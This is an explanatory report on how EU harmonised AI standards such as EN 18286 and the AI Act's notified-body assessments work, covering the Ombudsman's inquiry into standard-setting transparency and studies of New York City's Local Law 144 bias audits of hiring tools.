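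On 19 November 2025, the Commission also proposed a legislative package to simplify digital rules, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The part on AI became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the member states adopted it on 8 July 2026, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July, nine days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

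The regulation postponed the duties for systems in listed sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the second recital in its explanatory introduction, delayed standards made compliance harder than expected. The recital also cites member states' delays in setting up supervisory authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, so finished standards alone would not have made Europe ready.

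### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems for providers, was the first standard to complete the whole process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It gained its legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines quality as the fulfilment of regulatory requirements, whereas quality in ISO 9001 includes what customers expect. A hiring tool that is popular with recruiters but breaks the Act would therefore be of poor quality under EN 18286.

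Clauses 4 to 10 of the draft set out its requirements. Under clause 4, the provider identifies the laws that apply, lists the AI systems its quality management covers and writes a strategy for complying. The strategy includes choosing technical specifications, such as other harmonised standards, for each of the Act's essential requirements. Clauses 5 to 7 cover management's responsibilities, planning, resources, staff competence and communication.

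Clause 8 applies during a system's design and development. It covers risks, data, documentation, verification (checking that the system meets its specified requirements) and validation (checking that those requirements suit its intended purpose). Once the system is in use, Clause 9 requires the provider to control its suppliers, manage changes, monitor the system on the market, report serious incidents and correct nonconformities. Clause 10 requires regular reviews of the quality management system against clear and measurable criteria, and an extra review if the investigation of a serious incident finds the system inadequate.

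An annex advises providers to consult the people their systems could affect, starting before design begins. The hiring firm might ask older applicants and organisations that represent them what could go wrong, and learn that graduation years reveal age. The annex is only guidance, so a firm could skip the consultation and still conform to the standard.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

Europe often adopts international standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 already existed when the AI Act came into force. The Commission assessed whether the standard could cover Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, finding "foundational differences" between the two texts' concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

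In ISO management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the hiring firm's managers could accept a low shortlisting rate for older applicants because it fitted the firm's own criteria. Under EN 18286, they would have to ask whether the rate was compatible with the protection the law requires for applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights.

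Smith writes that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets the provider select controls from a list.

Work done for ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful for meeting EN 18286. JTC 21 reused some of the ISO standard's wording, including the documentation rules for nonconformities, and the draft of EN 18286 has a table that matches the clauses of the two standards. The table shows no counterpart for EN 18286's strategy for regulatory compliance or its clause on operation and control, so a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would probably have to do most of its new work on those two parts. Its existing certificate gives it no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

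Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 does not set a maximum difference between age groups or a minimum accuracy for hiring software. Other standards address those questions, but most are unfinished.

### Whether the presumption reaches Article 17

Each harmonised standard has an Annex ZA, a table that matches its clauses to the articles of the law. (Some supporting standards do without one.) In the enquiry draft of EN 18286, the table covers:

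- the first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up technical documentation
- Article 17(1), including all thirteen elements of the quality management system
- Article 72, on monitoring a system after it reaches the market.

The standard covers the risk management element only if the provider has a separate risk management system that complies with Article 9. The table marks Article 17(2), which lets providers apply the rules in proportion to their size, as "Not covered", so a small firm cannot use the standard to prove that a lighter version of quality management is enough.

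In its June 2025 request, the Commission summarised Article 40 as giving a presumption of conformity with the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15. That range excludes Articles 17 and 72. The draft standard's definition of "essential requirement" also refers to the part of the Act that contains Articles 8 to 15, although the standard's Annex ZA states that the presumption covers everything in its table. On a narrow reading, EN 18286 gives a formal presumption only for the sentence on technical documentation.

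A broader reading is that the citation does have an effect on Article 17, because the Commission asked for a standard on that article, received one and cited it, and the citation would otherwise have little purpose. Before publication, Smith wrote only that the standard would "hopefully" confer this presumption. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the announcement of the finished standard, promises companies "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity", especially with Article 17.

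The broader reading fits the purpose of the citation, but the narrow one fits the wording of Article 40 better. The difference may be small in practice, because an authority would struggle to fault a provider for following a standard that the Commission had requested and approved for Article 17. It could matter in court, where a provider without the presumption would have to prove that its quality management met that article.

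### The standards still to come

EN 18286 relies on several other standards. Its draft listed the following, along with a conformity assessment framework. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Draft | Subject | Main articles of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias in datasets and AI systems | 10 |
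| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of a system's operation | 12 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language-processing systems | 15 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision systems | 15 |

All of these were drafts in October 2025. The logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was the furthest along, with consensus on the text and a ballot a few weeks away. When CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286 in 2026, it said that standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come. The projects are confidential, so outsiders find it hard to follow their progress. ETUC refers readers who want details to their national standards body.

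For the hiring firm, the bias and dataset standards matter most. A standard on bias might specify how to measure differences between groups of applicants, which EN 18286 does not do. If the bias standard is not ready by 2 December 2027, when the firm's duties begin, the firm will have to interpret Article 10 for itself.

The schedule is still tight. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, a standard adopted in June 2027 would take effect in September, and providers would have less than three months to change their products and gather evidence. The Commission could fill the gap with guidance or with its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write such specifications unless the finished standards proved inadequate.

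The requests also cover only high-risk systems. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, although the Act allows for one. Developers of these models can instead use a code of practice to show that they comply.

### Who writes the standards

A company that helps write a harmonised standard helps decide what the law will mean in practice for itself and its competitors. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, found that 54 of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft and IBM had four members each, and civil society made up only 9 per cent of the membership.

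The Commission replied by citing a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If all 24 consultancy members were counted as independents, the companies' share in the campaign group's figures would fall to 38 per cent. But a consultant may work for the same companies that sit on the committee. Determining how many members represent companies would require knowing who the consultants' clients are, and CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

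Head counts are also a rough guide to influence, because some members can afford to attend far more meetings than others. The Commission acknowledges that the long process and the cost of taking part hold back groups that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. It gives four such organisations a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, including AI.

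These groups do have some power in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC chairs the inclusiveness task group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation ECOS mostly observes.

The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that technical standards need people who know how to build the technology, and that companies are the standards' main users. The campaign group wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argues that applying such a rule to JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't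 justify keeping affiliations secret, because a committee could publish each expert's employer and main clients without excluding anyone.

### Technical committees and fundamental rights

Safety standards for products such as kettles deal mostly with physical injuries, which engineers know how to measure. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret those rights. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that including fundamental rights in a product safety law might appear to be "a new challenge".

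Suppose JTC 21 wanted to limit the gap between the shortlisting rates of qualified older and younger applicants to five percentage points. Engineers can say how many test cases are needed to measure that gap reliably, but they have no special knowledge of what limit is fair. Judges and elected legislators have a better claim to decide that, although they may know less about the software.

The committee could avoid the question by asking each provider to set and justify its own limit. But the standard would be as open-ended as ISO/IEC 42001, and it might fail the Commission's checklist for leaving room for arbitrary choices. To make a standard more useful to auditors, a committee has to make more of these value judgements itself.

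One solution would be for legislators or the Commission to set the limits that involve rights, and for JTC 21 to write the methods for measuring them. The Act leaves room for this because the Commission can adopt common specifications if the standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. But somebody would still need to choose limits for many different uses, and the public may not agree on them.

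### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It argued that the Commission had failed to make the standard-setting process transparent, inclusive and accountable, even though harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice form the legal background. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard was part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the standard-setting process. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, which people usually have to buy from national standards bodies. A small firm, or a job applicant who suspects discrimination, should not have to pay to find out what the law involves.

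The Commission had earlier told the campaign group that it was "not responsible" for the content of standards or how CEN and CENELEC produce them. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and checking the result, but not for the technical content. It also accepted that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law. In its view, standards become part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites them, and earlier drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can stay confidential to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. By this reasoning, EN 18286 has been open to disclosure since October 2026, but the draft standard on bias is not.

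Outsiders can comment on a draft standard at the public enquiry, but by then a working group has already made most of the choices. They also can't see which proposals the group rejected or who opposed them.

CEN and CENELEC sent a statement with the Commission's reply. Their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. They pointed out that anyone can comment during the enquiry through a national member. They said they had also done more than was customary for other standards, including setting up a public website for JTC 21 and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

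The Ombudsman, Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

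The decision, dated 25 November 2026, found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho nevertheless suggested ways to improve transparency and encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies on it. The office announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

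The Ombudsman's decision supports the Commission's account of its own supervision. It does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced or that its standards protect rights well, because the Ombudsman examines EU institutions and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. Their private status also limits what the public can obtain under EU access-to-documents law. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the committee's minutes and its experts' affiliations. The responsible department replied that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations, although several of its officials can log in to the platform where CEN-CENELEC keeps the committee's papers.

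## When Europe requires an outside body to assess an AI system

Harmonised standards set out what the provider of a high-risk AI system should check. In most cases the provider can do the checking itself, because the EU AI Act requires an outside assessor for only some of these systems. That assessor is a notified body, which a member state designates and then reports, or "notifies", to the European Commission and the other member states. Article 43 of the Act determines which systems need a notified body.

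### The steps of Article 43

The European Commission's *Article 43*, an entry in its online guide to the Act, gives the original procedure. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. A provider of a high-risk system can now work through it in three steps:

1. If one of the product safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I applies to the system, such as the law on medical devices, the provider follows that law's own procedure. This holds even if the system also has a sensitive use listed in Annex III.
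2. If the system is one of the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, the provider needs a notified body unless it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. A provider that has applied them may choose internal control instead.
3. If the system has any other use listed in Annex III, the provider uses internal control.

A system must go through the procedure again if it is substantially modified. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

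| System | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification system | A notified body, or the provider if it has applied the standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that needs a notified body under medical device law | That notified body | 2 August 2028 |

### A CV-screening tool

The invented hiring-software firm falls under the third step, so it follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, divides the procedure into three checks. The firm confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17, that its technical documentation shows compliance with Articles 8 to 15, and that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.

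Nobody outside the firm has to see the software before employers start using it. If the firm never splits its test results by age, the software could go on sale even though it misses half of the qualified older applicants. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products already on sale, could find the fault later, but by then those applicants would have missed out on the jobs.

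The procedure stays the same when standards are missing. Without a European standard on bias, the firm would still assess itself, using its own reading of the law. It could hire an auditor, but the auditor's certificate would have no legal role under Article 43.

### A remote biometric identification system

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Suppose a company sells software that compares football fans' faces at a stadium gate with a list of banned fans.

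The company would need a notified body if it had to comply today, because Article 43 requires one where the relevant standards do not exist or the provider has applied only part of them. The only harmonised standard with legal effect, EN 18286, does not cover the software's accuracy, data or human oversight.

Now suppose that the Commission cites the remaining standards in 2027, and the company applies them in full and chooses internal control. The software and its error rate could be the same as before, but the law no longer requires an outside assessment, and the company itself decides whether it has applied the standards correctly. Late standards would therefore lead to more outside assessment, because if all the standards are ready before the duties begin, a biometric provider that applies them in full may never have to use a notified body.

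This arrangement makes some sense because, without a standard, somebody has to decide what the Act's "appropriate level" of accuracy means for a stadium, and an outsider is a better choice than the seller. A standard that set a maximum error rate would settle that question in advance, but it would not catch a provider that measured the error rate badly, for example by testing on too few older faces. Standards and auditors are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

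If a system intended for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions needs an outside assessment, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Article 43 does not exclude these systems from internal control, so the provider of a police system could also apply the standards and assess itself.

### AI software in a medical device

Software that marks possible tumours on scans is a medical device in its own right. It counts as high-risk under the AI Act's product rules only if medical device law requires a third-party assessment, which it does for most diagnostic software. A notified body then checks the AI Act's requirements and those of medical device law in a single procedure.

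The Omnibus made the AI part of this procedure more thorough. The original Article 43 applied only a few passages of Annex VII to products, mainly on access to data and models and on extra tests. The amended article also requires the provider's AI quality management system to be assessed and kept under surveillance. But by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements can stop applying.

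Some product laws, including the one on toys, let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. A maker of toys that contain high-risk AI can still do this, but only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer need not choose an outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of this system. The Commission will instead write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

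### How an organisation becomes a notified body

Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses and designates candidates, then monitors them. The European Commission's *Article 28* bars these authorities from selling consultancy or competing with the bodies they supervise. The officials who assess a candidate must not also decide on its designation.

According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, the German authorities that already designate notified bodies for other products also do so for AI in those products, unless lawmakers decide otherwise. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, already designates notified bodies for radio equipment, so it also designates them for AI in that equipment.

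A candidate states which AI systems it is competent to assess, using a list of codes that the Omnibus added to the Act. One set of codes covers products and biometric systems, and another covers the underlying technology. A candidate that wanted to assess the stadium software would apply for remote biometric identification (AIB 0201) and for machine learning on images and video (AIH 0204). AI agents come under a code for emerging technologies.

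Accreditation helps but is optional. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 29*, an unofficial edition of the amended text, a candidate submits an accreditation certificate "where one exists" and otherwise sends other documents to prove its competence. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object to an accredited candidate and two months to object to any other, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 30*. A member state can also ask its national accreditation body to assess and monitor candidates on its behalf. Accreditation is therefore one way to earn the state designation that the AI Act requires, whereas in the ISO/IEC 42001 system it is the main evidence that a certifier is competent.

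The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may help to design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The body must have liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

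Article 31 requires a notified body to have permanent access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements. The body can use contractors but must have enough expertise of its own to judge their work. These requirements are broader but less precise than those in ISO/IEC 42006 for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, which specify years of experience and hours of training. Article 31 gives no figures, so much depends on how strict each notifying authority is.

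### What a notified body examines

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of each AI system. The body can demand more evidence or tests if the documentation leaves doubts. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

The body also gets full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them for the assessment, remotely if necessary. This goes much further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, in which the client can withhold raw data if the certifier thinks it can do the audit without them. To get access to the model itself, the body must first exhaust all other reasonable ways of checking conformity and then make a reasoned request, and laws on trade secrets still apply.

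Suppose the stadium company tested its software on 50,000 fans who were not on the banned list. The software wrongly flagged 50 of them, and the company reported only this overall rate of 0.1 per cent. The notified body obtains the test data and finds that only 1,000 of the fans had dark skin. The software flagged 10 of them (1 per cent), compared with 40 of the other 49,000 (about 0.08 per cent). The body could order the company to run a larger test of fans with dark skin, and run one itself if the company's new test was still inadequate.

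The notified body would then have to decide whether an error rate of 1 per cent is acceptable. The Act gives no number, and in this scenario there is no standard to provide one. The company needed a notified body for that reason, so the law requires outside assessors for biometric systems in the cases where they have the least to measure against. Two competent bodies could therefore look at the same results and disagree.

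If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, which may carry conditions. If it fails, the body must refuse and give detailed reasons. A system that fails because of its training data needs retraining before the provider can apply again. After certification, the provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The body also audits the quality management system periodically and can retest certified systems during those audits. Annex VII sets no minimum frequency for the audits, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires at least one each calendar year.

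Providers choose and pay their notified body, which gives it a reason to be lenient. To limit shopping around for a lenient body, the Act requires a provider to declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must also report refusals, suspensions and withdrawals to their notifying authority, according to Springlex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies*. These rules make it harder for a provider to hide a failed assessment, but the body still depends on fees from the companies it judges.

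### When a certificate or an assessor fails

A certificate lasts at most four years for a system in Annex III and five years for one in a regulated product, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The provider can extend it after a reassessment. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it sets a deadline for the provider to fix the problem. If the provider misses the deadline, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, depending on how serious the problem is. The provider can appeal the body's decision.

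The notified body can also lose its own designation. Its notifying authority must investigate if it has good reason to think the body is failing in its duties, and the Commission can investigate too, according to compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Article 37*. The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The body then has ten days to tell its clients, and the authority must make it suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued.

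Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*, other certificates stay valid for nine months after a withdrawal if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them in writing. The authority can extend this period in steps of three months. These rules protect providers who suddenly lose their assessor, but only if another notified body has the time and expertise to take over.

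### Too few assessors, and what the Omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish a list of the bodies designated under the AI Act and the activities each may carry out. No reliable count of designations appears to be available outside that list. Before the Omnibus, Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies for AI medical devices. Candidates in those countries had nowhere to apply. In its Omnibus proposal, available on the parliamentary document exchange IPEX, the Commission planned guidelines on the competences and designation of notified bodies.

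The Omnibus tries to increase capacity by making better use of existing notified bodies. Where a product law provides for it, a candidate can apply once for designation under both that law and the AI Act. A body already recognised under several product laws needs only one AI Act designation to cover them all.

Notified bodies for medical devices and other Section A products can also assess AI before they have an AI Act designation, if an authority has already checked that they meet the main requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028. According to the introduction to the Omnibus, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the AI duties for medical devices begin. The amended article sets only a deadline for applying. A body that applies on time but is still waiting for a decision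 in February 2028 may not know whether it can continue assessing AI.

In another change, the Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to a notified body. The provider still pays the notified body directly. But the Commission appears to choose the body and can take the work away if the body does it badly, so the body has less reason to please the provider.

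### The argument over self-assessment

Recital 125 of the AI Act explains why outside assessment is the exception for systems that are not part of regulated products. Professional certifiers are experienced in product safety, but a hiring tool poses different kinds of risks. The recital therefore limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". In its 2021 proposal, the Commission had argued that internal checks with strong enforcement afterwards were a reasonable solution because the AI sector was very innovative and auditing expertise was only beginning to develop.

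The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee the EU's privacy rules, objected in a joint opinion that June. They wanted third parties to assess high-risk AI before sale as a general rule, partly because nobody yet fully understood the risks.

The shortage of auditors was a problem in 2021 and still is. Requiring an outside assessment for every system in Annex III would have left many providers waiting for an assessor, or encouraged member states to designate weak ones. Outside assessment can also fail, as it did when a notified body approved the quality system of the company that made the faulty PIP breast implants.

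But the argument from scarce expertise is partly circular, because a testing company has little reason to hire people who can audit hiring software if no law requires anyone to buy the audit. Enforcement after sale is also a weak substitute for outside assessment in uses such as recruitment, where the people harmed seldom know enough to complain. The critics have the better case for these uses, provided the requirement comes in gradually.

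The Act lets the Commission extend all or part of the notified body procedure to the other uses in Annex III without a new law, although Parliament or the member states could object. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity, so a continuing shortage of assessors would count as a reason to keep self-assessment. To include hiring software, the Commission would also have to add a new code to the list, because the current codes for Annex III cover only biometric systems.

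## Legally required audits without accredited auditors

New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, requires an independent audit of some hiring software. The city began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. The EU AI Act lets providers assess this kind of software themselves, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires audits of the largest online platforms. Legislators passed both Local Law 144 and the DSA before anyone accredited auditors for this kind of work.

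### Who needs an audit in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools". These tools use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score or classify people, and they "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the law applies to employers and employment agencies that fill jobs based at a New York office, including remote jobs attached to one. The law covers screening at any stage after a person has applied, but not searches of CV databases or invitations to apply. The employer, not the company that built the tool, must make sure the audit takes place, mainly because a city has little power over developers based elsewhere.

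A tool "substantially assists" a decision in only three cases: the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same CV-screening tool. One gives the tool's score 60 per cent of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40 per cent, so that employer needs an audit. The other reverses the percentages and probably doesn't need one, and someone who applies to both has no way of knowing about the difference.

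Lobbying helped narrow the definition. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the city's rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted the test to stay, and the city kept it.

### The bias audit and the impact ratio

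An employer may use a covered tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group rate to get that group's impact ratio.

Suppose 500 white and 500 Black candidates apply for a job. The tool advances 200 of the white applicants (40 per cent) and 140 of the Black applicants (28 per cent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70.

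Under the four-fifths rule, a longstanding rule of thumb, US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination that warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no passing mark. Under this law, an employer whose tool scores 0.70 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and the Department refers discrimination complaints to the city's human rights commission.

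Some tools score people but don't select anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. If 510 of 1,000 men and 490 of 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.96. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 130 men and 70 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

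Auditors should rely on data from the tool's real use, and may pool data from several employers. If there is too little for a statistically significant result, they can use "test data", for which the Department sets no requirements. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. They must not guess an applicant's race or sex.

New York's audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. The hypothetical hiring-software firm, whose product missed half of the qualified applicants over 55, could therefore complete the audit without the auditor discovering the fault.

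Employers must publish a summary of the results on their website or link to one. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios, and how many applicants were of unknown race or sex. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

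### Who counts as an independent auditor

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defines an independent auditor as someone who exercises "objective and impartial judgment" in the audit. The definition excludes anyone who works for the employer or the tool's vendor, anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company.

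These rules cover only independence. The Department keeps no list of approved auditors, and the law requires no training or experience, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 requires people who audit AI management systems to have years of relevant work experience. Anyone who meets the independence rules may therefore sign a bias audit. The rules also don't specify whether an auditor may sell advice to the client, which certifiers of AI management systems may not do.

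### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked the students' findings and wrote to employers in case the search had missed something.

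| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open in New York | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

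The data don't show how many of the 95 per cent of employers with no audit on their websites broke the law. An employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have an audit that it hasn't published. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

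Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. However, *Auditing Work* reports that, according to auditors, many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but the researchers could not establish why.

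Employers have a motive for keeping bad results private. A single violation that lasts all year would cost at most $547,500, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. A published ratio of 0.70 would help the plaintiff in such a suit. Because the law requires publication but sets no minimum ratio, an employer with a biased tool may find it safer to violate the law than to publish evidence that it broke anti-discrimination law.

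### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later found more bias audits for *Auditing the Audits*. They collected every one they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. The reports covered only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

In this larger collection, 53 per cent of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because one audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 30 ratios, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio is about 45 per cent. All the low ratios came from comparisons that involved race, and none from comparisons of men and women alone.

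Missing data are a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, usually because they had not stated it. Sometimes the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assigned all the unknown applicants to one group at a time, assuming first that the tool had rejected them all and then that it had selected them all.

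For example, suppose a group has 100 known applicants, of whom the tool selected 40, and the highest selection rate of any group is 45 per cent. The published ratio is then 40 ÷ 45, or 0.89. Suppose there are also 50 applicants of unknown race. If they all belonged to this group and the tool rejected them, the group's true rate would be 40 out of 150, and the ratio would be 0.59. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 90 out of 150 and the ratio 1.33.

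By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8, though the researchers acknowledge that the assumption behind it is extreme. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. Even the lower figure means that many reassuring ratios are unreliable.

The auditors also calculated the impact ratio differently, although it is the one thing the rules define exactly. The rules divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. An applicant reading two of these reports could easily compare figures that mean different things.

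About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will show roughly equal treatment of every group, whatever the real tool does. When a report uses pooled data, readers often cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

One auditor nonetheless declared that tools had "passed", including in audits where race or sex was missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. But the auditor is not to blame for every odd result, because the rules allow pooled data, test data and large gaps in the demographic records.

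### Auditors who define their own job

The interviews in *Auditing Work* help explain why the audits vary so much. Groves and colleagues spoke to 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023 and found little agreement on the auditor's role. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried out the audit and wrote the report, and some advised on how to reduce bias. Two interviewees offered to certify that an audit had followed proper methods, but both also carried out audits. In an accredited system, a separate body that doesn't sell audits would do that checking.

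Interviewees disagreed about whether auditors should advise the clients they audit. Some thought that an auditor who helps a client fix a problem can no longer judge the result, and two pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. One auditor replied that a client with messy records needs help before anyone can audit it well. This is a fair point, but it supports hiring one firm to help with the records and another to do the audit.

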